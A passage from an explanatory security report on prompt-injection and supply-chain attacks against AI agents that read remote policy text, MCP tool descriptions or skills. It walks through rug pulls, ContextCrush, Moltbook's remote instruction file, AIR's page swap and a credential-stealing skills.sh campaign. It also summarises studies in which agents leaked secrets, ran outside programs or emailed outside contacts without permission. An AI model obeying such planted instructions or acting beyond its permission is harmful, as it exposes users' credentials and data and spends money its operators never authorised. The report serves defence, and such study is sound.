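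A person's approval can also stay in force after the service changes. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval, and that users often don't hear about the change. A service that was harmless when approved could therefore later reach sensitive resources. The agency cites a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious MCP server, connected to the same agent as a legitimate one, to take messages from WhatsApp. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. Security researchers call this a rug pull, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists swapping a tool's description after a security review as a common example.

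*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners to see whether they asked for approval again when a tool began to accept a wider range of inputs. It found no evidence that any did, though it could not determine the answer for two. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, kept its approvals under the same tool identifier. One developer toolkit had an optional check that flagged every change.

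In one example, a tool that ran commands on the user's computer gained an input called `shell`, which let the agent choose the program that would interpret the command. Every old request still worked, so the change met the usual standard of software compatibility. But a rule written for one interpreter might not restrict the same command in another.

Compatibility and authority require opposite comparisons. If *S* is the set of requests the old version accepted and *S′* is the set the new version accepts, the update is compatible when

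S ⊆ S′,

because everything that used to work still does. The original approval covers the new version only when

S′ ⊆ S,

because then the agent can't do anything new. Ameur and colleagues apply the second test to the inputs that affect what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs, and by default treat every input as one of these. They examined 604 releases of 39 public server packages and found 1,197 changes to the inputs of existing tools. Of these, 580 were compatible, and 412 of the compatible changes allowed something new. By hand, they identified at least 76 that added or widened an input with real authority, such as the destination for data. A few packages produced most of these, so the counts show that the problem exists without showing how common it is.

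Even a client that applied the second test would miss both attacks on the refund policy. The shop approves a tool that fetches the current policy. When an attacker edits the policy, the text the tool returns changes, but its name, description and inputs stay the same. Ameur and colleagues tested a similar case, with a script in place of a language model, in which a server changed its behaviour but not its schema. The attack succeeded under every rule they tried, including one that required approval after any schema change.

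### The gap between checking and use

Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Let *d(t)* be the text that the policy service delivers at time *t*. If somebody checks the policy at one time and the agent fetches it at another, the result of the check applies only if

d(t_check) = d(t_use).

The gap between checking and use disappears if the agent's software checks the same reply it passes to the model. A schema or keyword filter can work this way. Human review usually can't, because a customer is waiting and nobody is available to read the policy before each refund. The reviewer therefore reads the policy in advance, and the agent acts on a copy it fetches later.

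Repeated checks reduce the risk, but only slightly when an attack is brief. If the shop scans its policy once a day and an attacker alters it for ten minutes at a random time, the scan has a 10 in 1,440 chance, or about 0.7%, of happening during the attack. Huang and colleagues recommend periodic scans to catch tools that turn malicious, but *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that they don't specify how often to scan.

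Validation is harder when the publisher runs the service. Someone who downloads a program can compute its digest and compare it with that of the copy a reviewer examined. A skill stored as a file can be checked the same way, as long as it doesn't send the agent to a web page for the rules. A remote service produces each reply on request, so its operator, or an attacker who has taken it over, can change the text without issuing a new version, restore it an hour later, or send one version to a scanner and another to the shop's agent. Reading the public source code doesn't rule this out because, as Ox Security points out, a remote MCP server can run different code from the code its publisher displays.

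Public records would not reveal such a change either. Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found that it stores general descriptions, package names and server addresses, but no tool definitions, so it can't show when a definition changes. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one recorded version, 40.6% had changed at least one of the stored fields while keeping the same identifiers. Many of those changes were probably harmless, since even a reworded description counts. More worryingly, 4.2% had moved their remote service to a different host under the same registered name. A company may move hosts for ordinary reasons, but the protocol doesn't notify installed clients of the move, whatever the reason.

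Ox Security's later *Plug and Pray* report suggests that publisher-run services are common. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the firm analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026 and reported that:

- it could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code;
- 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so outsiders could not verify the code in use;
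- 82% were malicious in the first version the firm observed.

The total of 542,207 includes npm packages, Python packages and agent skills as well as MCP servers, so it is not the denominator for these percentages. The magazine does not give the number of MCP servers. The 82% only makes sense as a share of servers the firm had already flagged, and the other two percentages may have the same base. Without knowing the base, readers can infer little from the percentages about MCP servers in general. Ox's commercial interest in the problem is another reason for caution.

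If the 82% is roughly right, most malicious servers never had a clean version, so a careful check at the start would catch more of them than watching for later changes. The shop, by contrast, wrote the original policy itself. An attacker has to change that policy, and the shop can compare the altered version with the original if it kept a copy outside the service.

### The case for light checking

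Automatic checks need not slow an agent much. Ameur and colleagues built a proxy that checks each tool call against the approved schema, and it added about half a millisecond per call. Deciding whether a changed tool needed new approval typically took 22 milliseconds, though the slowest decision took more than ten seconds.

Human review is a greater burden. The releases Ameur and colleagues studied included 565 updates from one version to the next. Asking a person to approve every change to an existing tool's inputs or description would have required 2,004 approvals, not counting new tools. Asking only about changed inputs reduced this to 1,197, and their own rule reduced it to 645. The first reduction comes from skipping changes that affected only a description. But descriptions are the text that matters most for prompt injection, because the model reads them and an attacker can put instructions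 in them.

Delay also has risks, because it slows the rule changes that a product recall requires and can hold up security fixes. Corelight, a network security company, ran into the second problem when it froze the software for five MCP servers. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the installed packages stayed the same through 457 launches. But when Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions available that day, including some that were important for security.

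Given these drawbacks, light checking is easiest to justify where text changes often and the agent can do little harm with it. A refund policy, by contrast, directs payments and probably changes only a few times a year, so the shop can reasonably read every change. The shop could also borrow Ameur and colleagues' distinction between wider and narrower authority, letting a lower refund limit take effect immediately and holding a higher one for review. An attacker could still annoy customers by cutting the limit to zero, but could not raise it to $5,000 without someone noticing. A product recall also requires a higher limit, however, so the shop would need somebody available to approve it quickly.

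## How attackers get control of the text, with documented cases

An attacker must be able to change a policy's text to exploit the gap between checking the policy and using it. The table lists five positions from which someone can change what the shop's refund agent reads.

| Attacker's position | How someone might get there | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| On the network path | Taking over a router or proxy between the agent and the service | Replies that pass through, if the attacker can get around the encryption |
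| In control of the server or domain | Breaking into the server, or registering a domain or account name that its owner gave up | Every reply, with the option of sending different text to different agents |
| Holding an author's account | Stealing the password of an employee who edits the refund policy | Any document that the employee may edit |
| Contributing to a shared service | Signing up as an ordinary member | The attacker's own entries |
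| Holding the signing key or publishing pipeline | Stealing the key, or altering the software that releases new versions | New versions that pass the signature check |

Encryption stops most attacks on the network path, but only if the agent's software checks the service's certificate. Developers sometimes turn this check off to get around an error. None of the cases in this section began with an attack on the network path.

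An attacker who controls the server has much more power. Controlling the domain is nearly as good, because the attacker can point it at a new server with a valid certificate.

An attacker with an author's stolen account changes the policy in the same editor the shop's staff use. The service delivers the new text as an ordinary update and records the edit as the employee's. The account may give access to only a few documents, but attack A, the higher refund limit, requires changing only one number in one of them.

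Some services deliver text from members of the public alongside their own, so an attacker can contribute text without stolen access. An agent may not treat public text differently from the service's own. Contributors can edit only their own entries, but an agent that takes an entry as an instruction may do things unrelated to the entry's subject.

An attacker who steals only the signing key can produce an altered policy that looks genuine, but still has to get it to the agents, perhaps by also taking over the server. The publishing pipeline that builds new versions often signs and releases them too, so an attacker who controls it may need nothing else.

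Most of the cases below involve technologies closely related to policy services, such as documentation servers and agent skills. None involves an attacker altering an organisation's own policies. The cases are good evidence of attackers' methods, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone attacks policy services themselves.

### Why one change can reach many agents

Organisations use policy services so that one edit will reach every agent, and an attacker's edit spreads in the same way. Suppose each agent fetches the text once every *P* minutes, the agents' schedules are unrelated, and an altered version stays up for *L* minutes. The share of agents that receive it is

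min(1, L/P).

If an attacker altered the text for ten minutes, the change would reach about 4% of agents that check every four hours and a third of those that check every half hour. If the change stayed up for half an hour, it would reach all the agents that check every half hour.

The attacker also doesn't need to steal each user's password. *Plugin4Shell*, an article by AIR, a company that sells protection for agent add-ons, points out that an agent has the same access as the employee who runs it, and that add-ons inherit this access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise warns that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent has already signed in to. If an altered policy leads the shop's agent to pay a $900 refund, the payment system receives a normal request from an agent that is allowed to make it.

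The same altered text can therefore have very different effects, depending on what each agent can do. If 500 shops subscribed to one policy service and an attacker added attack B's order to email out customer records, only agents that can read those records and send email could leak them. Attack A would cost money only at shops whose agents can pay refunds.

Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that the software developer Simon Willison calls one especially risky combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The refund agent has all three, and attack B uses them, but attack A works without sending any private data outside. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by Irregular, another security company, gives a broader version that covers attack A: the agent has authority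 over something valuable, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can take actions with outside effects.

### ContextCrush: instructions from library owners

Context7, run by the company Upstash, is an MCP server that supplies AI coding assistants with current documentation for software libraries. It also let each library's owner add custom rules, which were instructions to the assistant about how to use the documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 delivered these rules without filtering or changing them.

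The security firm Noma discovered the problem and named it ContextCrush. An attacker could register a new library with a GitHub account, write malicious rules for it and wait for developers' assistants to look it up. In Noma's demonstration, a developer made a routine request for documentation, and the rules led the assistant to search for files containing passwords and access keys, send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then delete local files on the pretext of cleaning up.

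The attacker contributes to Context7, a shared service, and never has to break into it. The rules work much like attack B. A library's owner can reasonably tell assistants how to use the library, but has no authority over the passwords of the developers who use it.

The number of developers at risk is hard to estimate. The server had more than 8 million downloads, but only assistants that queried it about the attacker's library would have received the malicious rules. The attacker would have had to attract developers to that library, although Noma's researchers warned that attackers can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores.

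Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash started work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that included sanitising the rules. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack, so ContextCrush is a vulnerability report with a demonstration.

The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities six months after Noma's report. NIST's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), published on 18 August, lists Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 as affected. The record doesn't mention the February fix, so it is unclear whether an older copy is still at risk when it connects to the repaired platform. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, the advisory behind the record, credits Eli Ainhorn of Noma and rates the flaw 6.4 out of 10, or medium, though Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. NIST had not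 added its own score.

In its score, VulnCheck recorded no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability on Context7 itself, but high losses of all three on the systems connected to it. This pattern is natural for a service that delivers instructions, because the service can keep working normally while the agents that read from it do the damage. Monitoring the server's health would therefore not reveal the attack.

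Context7 is a documentation server rather than a policy service, but its custom rules closely resemble policy text because agents received them from a remote service as guidance on how to act.

### Moltbook's remote instruction file

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, went further and told agents to return regularly for instructions. Many of its members ran on OpenClaw, an always-on assistant that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a list of tasks that the agent performs at regular intervals. Willison quoted Moltbook's installation skill, which had the agent add a task to this list. If at least four hours had passed since the last check, the agent was to fetch a file from Moltbook's website "and follow it". ClawHub's *Molt Skills*, a review on a public registry of skills, quotes a version with an interval of 30 minutes. By the formula above, an agent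 that checks every 30 minutes is eight times as likely to fetch the file during a ten-minute alteration as one that checks every four hours.

The file's contents were mild. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, it suggested how often to check messages, browse and post, and was worded as a reminder more than a strict rule. But Moltbook's operator could replace it with anything, and so could anyone who took over the server or the domain. ClawHub warned people considering the skill that an operator could change their agents' behaviour by editing the hosted documents. Irregular similarly argued that someone who compromised the maintainer's publishing channel could push new instructions to agents across the network.

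These warnings are about a risk in the design, and neither ClawHub nor Irregular reported that anyone had maliciously changed the file. Moltbook is the closest of these cases to a policy service, because agents fetched the file to follow its instructions. The main difference is that a social network's suggestions about when to post matter less than a company's rules about money.

Agents also read posts by other members, which gives attackers a separate way to influence them. Snyk's *moltbook* (2026), an automated security audit of the skill from March, listed two separate risks and rated both as medium: that posts and messages from strangers could influence what an agent did next, and that the remote instruction files controlled the agent directly.

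#### The exposed database

On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read and write its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the website's public code contained a database key. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules limiting what it allows, but Moltbook had not set any. Outsiders could read the access tokens of 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services.

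Moltbook blocked access to the most sensitive tables within two hours of Wiz's first contact. Wiz then found that outsiders could still write to the public tables, and confirmed this by changing an existing post. Moltbook fixed this 13 minutes after Wiz discovered it, and finished the last fix at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after the first contact.

The exposure gave an outsider two of the five positions at once. Write access to the database carried much of the power of controlling the server, and the exposed tokens would have let the outsider post as any agent on the site. Wiz's vulnerability report did not describe any malicious use, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so others might have too.

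The exposure let outsiders change text that many agents were about to read, and Wiz did change a post. This does not prove that outsiders could also rewrite the agents' standing instructions, because Wiz did not change the heartbeat file and its findings do not establish that the file was in the database.

#### Zenity's test with ordinary posts

Researchers at the security company Zenity tested whether they could influence agents using only the features open to any member. They chose a harmless goal, getting agents to open a link to a website that counted visitors.

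The researchers' first post attracted a few visits, but newer posts soon buried it, and Moltbook suspended the account when they tried to post the same text again. They then copied Moltbook's feed to their own server, replaced one post with theirs and watched how test agents reacted. The agents, which ran on several models including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude, largely ignored simple prompt injections and skipped posts that looked like spam. Posts written as stories and posts about agents' own configuration did better.

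The researchers returned to Moltbook with the more successful styles. They ran several accounts, published automatically generated variations and voted for their own posts. In less than a week, Zenity Labs counted more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries.

This was a demonstration from the contributor's position and did not involve policy text. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of agents, since agents can use several addresses or share one. The address count is also small compared with the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, although Wiz traced those to only about 17,000 human owners.

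Zenity argues that the same method could have delivered far more harmful instructions. That is plausible, but opening a link is normal for a reader of a social network, so the test doesn't show how many agents would have obeyed such instructions. Zenity's lab results give some reason to expect fewer, because the agents ignored the cruder injections.

Irregular describes how a contributor could gain more lasting influence. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own heartbeat list. If a malicious post got the agent to copy an instruction into that list, the agent would read it at every heartbeat, even after Moltbook had deleted the post. The instruction would then look like part of the user's own configuration. Irregular does not report a case of this happening.

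### AIR's experiment: changing the page behind a reviewed link

In June 2026, AIR published an experiment that used two positions in turn. AIR built a skill advertised as a way to design a landing page for a user's brand with Stitch, Google's design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructed the case from AIR's report and the traces on GitHub. The skill instructed the agent to treat Stitch's online documentation as the ground truth, install the required software if it was missing, and avoid bothering the user with technicalities.

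Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written all of these instructions. The only false detail was the documentation address, which pointed to a look-alike domain that AIR owned.

AIR first submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Its maintainers accepted the skill after a few days. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. According to The Hacker News, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation during this period, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.

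After people had installed the skill, AIR used its control of the domain to replace the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. The skill itself never changed, and Hoppe found the file still online in September.

One scanner's report suggests that there was another problem besides the later swap. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit of the skill dated 23 April, recorded that the skill sent agents to an outside page for installation instructions, but described this as a standard setup procedure and the address as "the vendor's domain". Although no scanner could have read a page that AIR had not yet written, this one could have found that Google did not own the address. A reviewer of the shop's refund skill could make the same mistake if the skill linked to a plausible address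 that the shop did not own.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed this figure, and that AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. The method would work just as well with a much smaller audience.

The experiment was a demonstration, but it ran on real users' machines. Although it involved installation instructions rather than a policy service, it applies directly to a refund skill that links to the current rules.

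#### Taking over an abandoned address

AIR had to persuade people to install something new. An attacker might also be able to take over an address that an existing skill uses. Some marketplaces list skills but leave the files on GitHub, where each file's address includes the name of its owner's account. If the owner renames the account, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at the old address. GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, but the names of less popular repositories may remain available.

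For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues registered abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names, without creating the repositories. They found seven vulnerable repositories. Two marketplaces, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, directed users to these repositories for a total of 121 skills. On skills.sh, the affected skills had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars, so they may have missed others. They kept the account names so that no one else could use them.

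This report described a hosting vulnerability, and no attack is known. AIR later gave much larger numbers, saying that repository takeovers had affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents. Like the 26,000, these figures are AIR's own.

ClawHub is less exposed to this problem because it stores and distributes the skills itself, so it doesn't depend on an address someone else controls. But an attacker who broke into ClawHub could change many skills at once.

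### The skills.sh campaign: harmless first, harmful later

In July 2026, somebody carried out a similar plan with the aim of stealing passwords. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign that imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use, and spread largely through skills.sh. The main events in the Paperclip part were as follows:

- On 2 July, the attacker registered a look-alike domain and made a complete copy of the Paperclip project under a similar name on GitHub.
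- By 5 July, skills.sh was listing the copied skills, which still matched the genuine ones.
- On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the project, leaving the skills unchanged.
- On 11 July, the attacker added a harmful setup guide to the skills. They were already among the most popular on the site that day, with about 46,600 installations across six skills.
- On 2 August, the skills came down after Zenity reported them.

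The main skill files still described legitimate work and directed the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so many tasks would never have involved the harmful text. The guide claimed that the attacker's copy was the only supported version and instructed the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and similar files, and sent what it found to the attacker. Zenity ran the skills in a test environment and saw the server deliver the program and the program collect credentials.

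The guide also included an instruction not to check the server's certificate during the download, so someone on the network path could have replaced the attacker's program with another one. An agent that follows such instructions can lose the protection that an encrypted connection normally provides.

Of the five positions, the attacker held an author's account. They opened their own account and published a convincing copy of Paperclip, rather than stealing its developers' account. They could then revise the skills after people had installed them, just as they could have with a stolen account, but without having to defeat anyone's security. Copying a real project also made theirs look more credible. Holzbauer and colleagues found that checking whether a skill fits the surrounding project clears up many false alarms, but a complete copy of a real project would probably pass that check. The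 researchers acknowledged that a sophisticated attacker could build a repository to look harmless.

The attacker also released a Python package through their own publishing pipeline. The package's public source code was harmless, but the automated release process published a different file containing the malicious program, so reading the source would not have revealed it. A policy service could have the same problem if reviewers approve a document in the editor and the pipeline delivers a different one.

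Defenders caught one of the attacker's two Python packages within about two hours of publication and the other within about one hour, but the harmful skills lasted three weeks. One likely reason is that the packages contained malicious code, which existing scanners are good at finding, while the skills contained written instructions to fetch such code from elsewhere.

The campaign was a real attack, but its scale is uncertain. The displayed installation counts for the whole family of skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of people, since one person could install several of the skills or the same one repeatedly, and that the number of victims is unknown. The attacker could presumably have inflated the counts too. Some installations happened before the skills became harmful, and a user would have lost credentials only if the agent ran the program.

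The harmful text was a setup guide inside a skill, not text from a policy service. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete the copies on their own machines. With a policy service, the shop could correct the text once and its agents would receive the correction at their next fetch, although this would not recover refunds the agents had already paid.

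## How models respond to policy text they did not get from their operator

An attacker who has changed the shop's refund policy still needs the agent to act on the new text. Whether the agent does so depends partly on how much authority the model gives to text from a tool rather than from its operator, the shop. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, but a policy service fits awkwardly into that ranking because the shop wants the agent to obey what the tool returns.

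### How developers rank instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October edition gives every instruction a level of authority, from highest to lowest:

- root, for fixed rules in the document that nobody can override;
- system, for rules that only OpenAI can set;
- developer, for instructions from whoever builds the application, such as the shop;
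- user, for requests from the person using it, such as a customer;
- guideline, for defaults that the model may drop when the context suggests it should;
- no authority, for tool results, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages.

A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, so a customer can't cancel the shop's $200 limit by asking. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one. It should ignore any instruction in a tool result "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to it".

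This approach dates from 2024, when *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace and colleagues, proposed training models to prioritise privileged instructions. OpenAI published its first Model Spec the same year. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised the order of priority as platform, developer, user, tool, and quoted the Spec's rule that models must treat instructions inside tool outputs as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still puts this "chain of command" at the core of the Spec.

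Models are trained to follow the ranking, but nothing forces them to. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. It measures compliance with 596 short test conversations, some with tool messages, that cover 225 of the document's clauses.

The application labels each message with its source, and the model cannot change the label, so the policy's authority depends on how the shop delivers it. If the shop's software fetches the policy in advance and pastes it into the developer message, the model should give all of it the shop's authority, including any paragraph an attacker has added. If the agent fetches the same policy with a tool, the text starts with no authority. Tool descriptions are a less obvious case. In OpenAI's format, a system or developer message lists the available tools and their documentation, so a description written by whoever runs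 an MCP server may reach the model in a more authoritative message than the tool's results do.

### How far a delegation reaches

Suppose the shop's developer message says, "Before deciding on a refund, fetch the current policy and follow it." This delegates some authority to the policy service but doesn't specify how much.

Under the Model Spec, an instruction does not apply if it conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher one. The shop's sentence, as worded, covers the whole policy, including attack B's order to email customer records to an outside address. The intent is narrower, since the shop wants the policy to determine who gets refunds and has no reason to let it determine where customer records go. The model has to infer that limit. Attack A, which raises the refund limit to $5,000, fits both the wording and the intent.

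*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports two experiments on how well models infer such limits. The first used 300 scenarios from email, coding, project management and finance. In each, a user allowed the agent to handle one kind of request from a particular sender, without saying what was excluded, and the sender then asked for something the permission didn't cover. In some runs, the sender had already made one to ten legitimate requests.

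The second used 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained two requests. The agent had permission for one, an internal task such as updating a tracker, but not for the other, writing to an outside contact. In half of the conditions, the agent's instructions also required approval for external messages. The table shows how often the models wrote to the outside contact without permission.

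| Model | First experiment, no earlier requests | First experiment, after legitimate requests | Second experiment, no stated boundary | Second experiment, stated boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

The second experiment resembles attack B, in which the same text contains a legitimate refund rule and an illegitimate order to send an email. It suggests a simple precaution the shop could take, which is to state in the developer message that the policy governs only whether to pay a refund and how much, and can't authorise sending data anywhere. The first experiment is less encouraging, because an agent that starts afresh with each customer has no history to learn from.

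Neither experiment involved a policy document or an attacker. The unauthorised requests came from colleagues and other permitted senders, and nobody had worded them to get around the boundary. A model might be more likely to obey a document its operator has told it to follow, and a determined attacker would presumably succeed more often than a careless colleague.

### Malicious skills written as compliance rules

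Agent software often adds a skill's text to the model's main instructions, unlike a tool result. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how an attacker could exploit this by writing harmful instructions as if they were compliance rules.

Liu and colleagues wrote twelve malicious skills that contained no code, so the agent had to write the code itself to do any harm. Six skills described collecting a computer's settings, which can include access keys, as routine reporting to another office. The other six described downloading and running an outside program as ordinary maintenance. Each skill was paired with 50 harmless tasks, making 600 tests, which were run on three agent frameworks (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) with three models. For each combination of framework and model, the success rate for each kind of attack is therefore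 based on 300 tests.

| Model | Full leak, average | Full leak, peak | Outside program run, average | Outside program run, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.11% | 77.67% (Codex) | 30.56% | 46.67% (Codex) |
| GLM-5 | 52.45% | 63.00% (Codex) | 25.88% | 52.30% (OpenClaw) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.00% | 42.00% (Claude Code) | 64.44% | 67.33% (OpenClaw) |

Each average covers the three frameworks, and each peak is the rate on the framework where the attack worked best. The framework made a large difference for some models. On Claude Code, GLM-5 ran the outside program in 2.67% of tests and GPT-5.4 mini in 5.33%, but MiniMax-M2.7 still did so in 64.33%.

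A leak counted as full only if the attacker's server received the exact secrets. In many other tests, the agent contacted the server but sent harmless or incomplete data. In total, the agents sent something to the attacker in 82% of tests with GPT-5.4 mini, 77% with GLM-5 and 85% with MiniMax-M2.7. The three models sent data at similar rates and differed more in what they sent. In one example, the model misread the skill's vague wording and sent basic details about the machine instead of its keys.

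This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that more capable and better-aligned models are more vulnerable to such skills, for which they cite GPT-5.4 mini's high rate of full leaks. GPT-5.4 mini ran the outside program less than half as often as MiniMax-M2.7, and its higher leak rate may partly reflect a better understanding of what the skill asked for. Three models are also too few to establish a general trend.

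Two scanners, SkillScan and LLM Guard, detected none of the original skills. They had caught between 62% and nearly 100% of the malicious skills containing code from earlier research. If the zero refers to the twelve original skills, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 22% at 95% confidence. Even so, the result fits what one would expect for a policy service, where an attacker's order would also be prose with no code to detect.

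Liu and colleagues then took 60 failed attempts to run an outside program on Claude Code and had another model rewrite the skills used in them. One round of rewriting raised the success rate to 31.67% for GLM-5, and two rounds raised it to 18.33% for GPT-5.4 mini. By the third round, the rates had fallen to 5.00% and 1.67%. Small changes in wording evidently matter a great deal, so the shop can't conclude much from seeing its agent refuse one version of an attack.

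The leak results are more relevant to the shop because its agent could carry out attack B without writing any code. But the study tested coding agents with wide access to a computer and began after the user had installed the skill, so it does not give a success rate for text fetched from a policy service. Without a neutrally worded version of the skills for comparison, it also can't show how much the compliance wording contributed.

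### A public competition in prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each participant could insert text into one outside source that the agent would read during its task, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

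Participants made 271,588 attack attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when the rate per attempt is low, a persistent attacker can succeed in many scenarios. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts by strategy. The table shows the most and least successful strategies for which they report clear results, along with several that a forged policy might use.

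| Strategy | Attempts using it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insert fake reasoning steps | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Imitate a system message | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Claim a valid justification | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Pose as an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Order the model to override its rules | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| Claim that a legitimate goal requires the action | 41,416 | 3.1% |
| Redefine ordinary words | 34,273 | 1.9% |

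Apart from the last, these rates are close together. An average attempt combined about four strategies, and participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the table can't show that any one strategy caused an attack to succeed. It does suggest that posing as an authority was not especially effective against these models.

Some of the successful attacks resembled false policies. One group of 11 attacks used formal documents that claimed to replace the agent's normal guidelines, and worked in eight scenarios and on five models. Another group of 18 used conspicuously formatted lists of high-priority rules, and worked in seven scenarios and on six models. Each group came from a single participant, so these counts are weak evidence of how often other people's versions would work.

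Some differences between the competition and a compromised policy service raise the competition's rates, and others lower them. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked for separate safety filters to be off, so real attackers would usually have a harder time. But the competition's agents had not been told to obey the emails and web pages that carried the attacks, whereas the shop's agent has been told to follow the policy. Every target action was also clearly against the user's interests, so the competition is informative about attack B but not about attack A, where a $900 refund under a $5,000 limit looks like a normal part of the agent's job.

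### Whether official wording helps an attacker

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied the wording of an attack while keeping its goal the same. Rashidi placed an instruction in the first tool result that GPT-4o-mini received in each of 20 scenarios. Official-sounding instructions, such as supposed system updates and compliance requests, succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 5 for plain instructions with no justification.

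The gap is large, but a gap at least that big would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the wording made no difference (p = 0.054). Rashidi calculates that a reliable test would have needed about 28 trials for each wording. The breakdown by type of attack is even weaker evidence, with only four trials in each cell. Instructions that claimed to help the user succeeded in 11 trials, and those that assigned the model a new role succeeded in 15, so official wording was not uniquely effective.

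The instruction's position also seemed to matter. The official wording succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when it was in the first tool's result, but in only 4 of 20 when it was in the second's. Most of the difference came from agents finishing before they used the second tool. When agents did reach the instruction, they obeyed it in 12 of 18 trials at the first position and 4 of 7 at the second. The shop's agent always fetches the policy before deciding on a refund, so it would not avoid the instruction by finishing early.

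Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared wordings on a much larger scale, using 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in only one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be welcome. The false claims used eight techniques, including invented policies, invented approvals from managers and invented earlier agreements. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to either version.

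Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim of permission and 49.8% of those that didn't. SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claims added only three or four percentage points because both models were already exceeding the limits of the user's request. These figures combine all eight techniques, so they don't isolate the effect of an invented policy.

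Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, performed close to chance at identifying which email in a pair contained the false claim, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is understandable, since nothing in an email shows whether the recipient's company has the policy the sender mentions.

The evidence that official wording makes attacks more effective is weak. Such wording may matter even less in attacks through a policy service, because the shop has already told the model to follow the policy, so the attacker doesn't need to write a convincing claim of authority.

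### The argument that injection may be unavoidable

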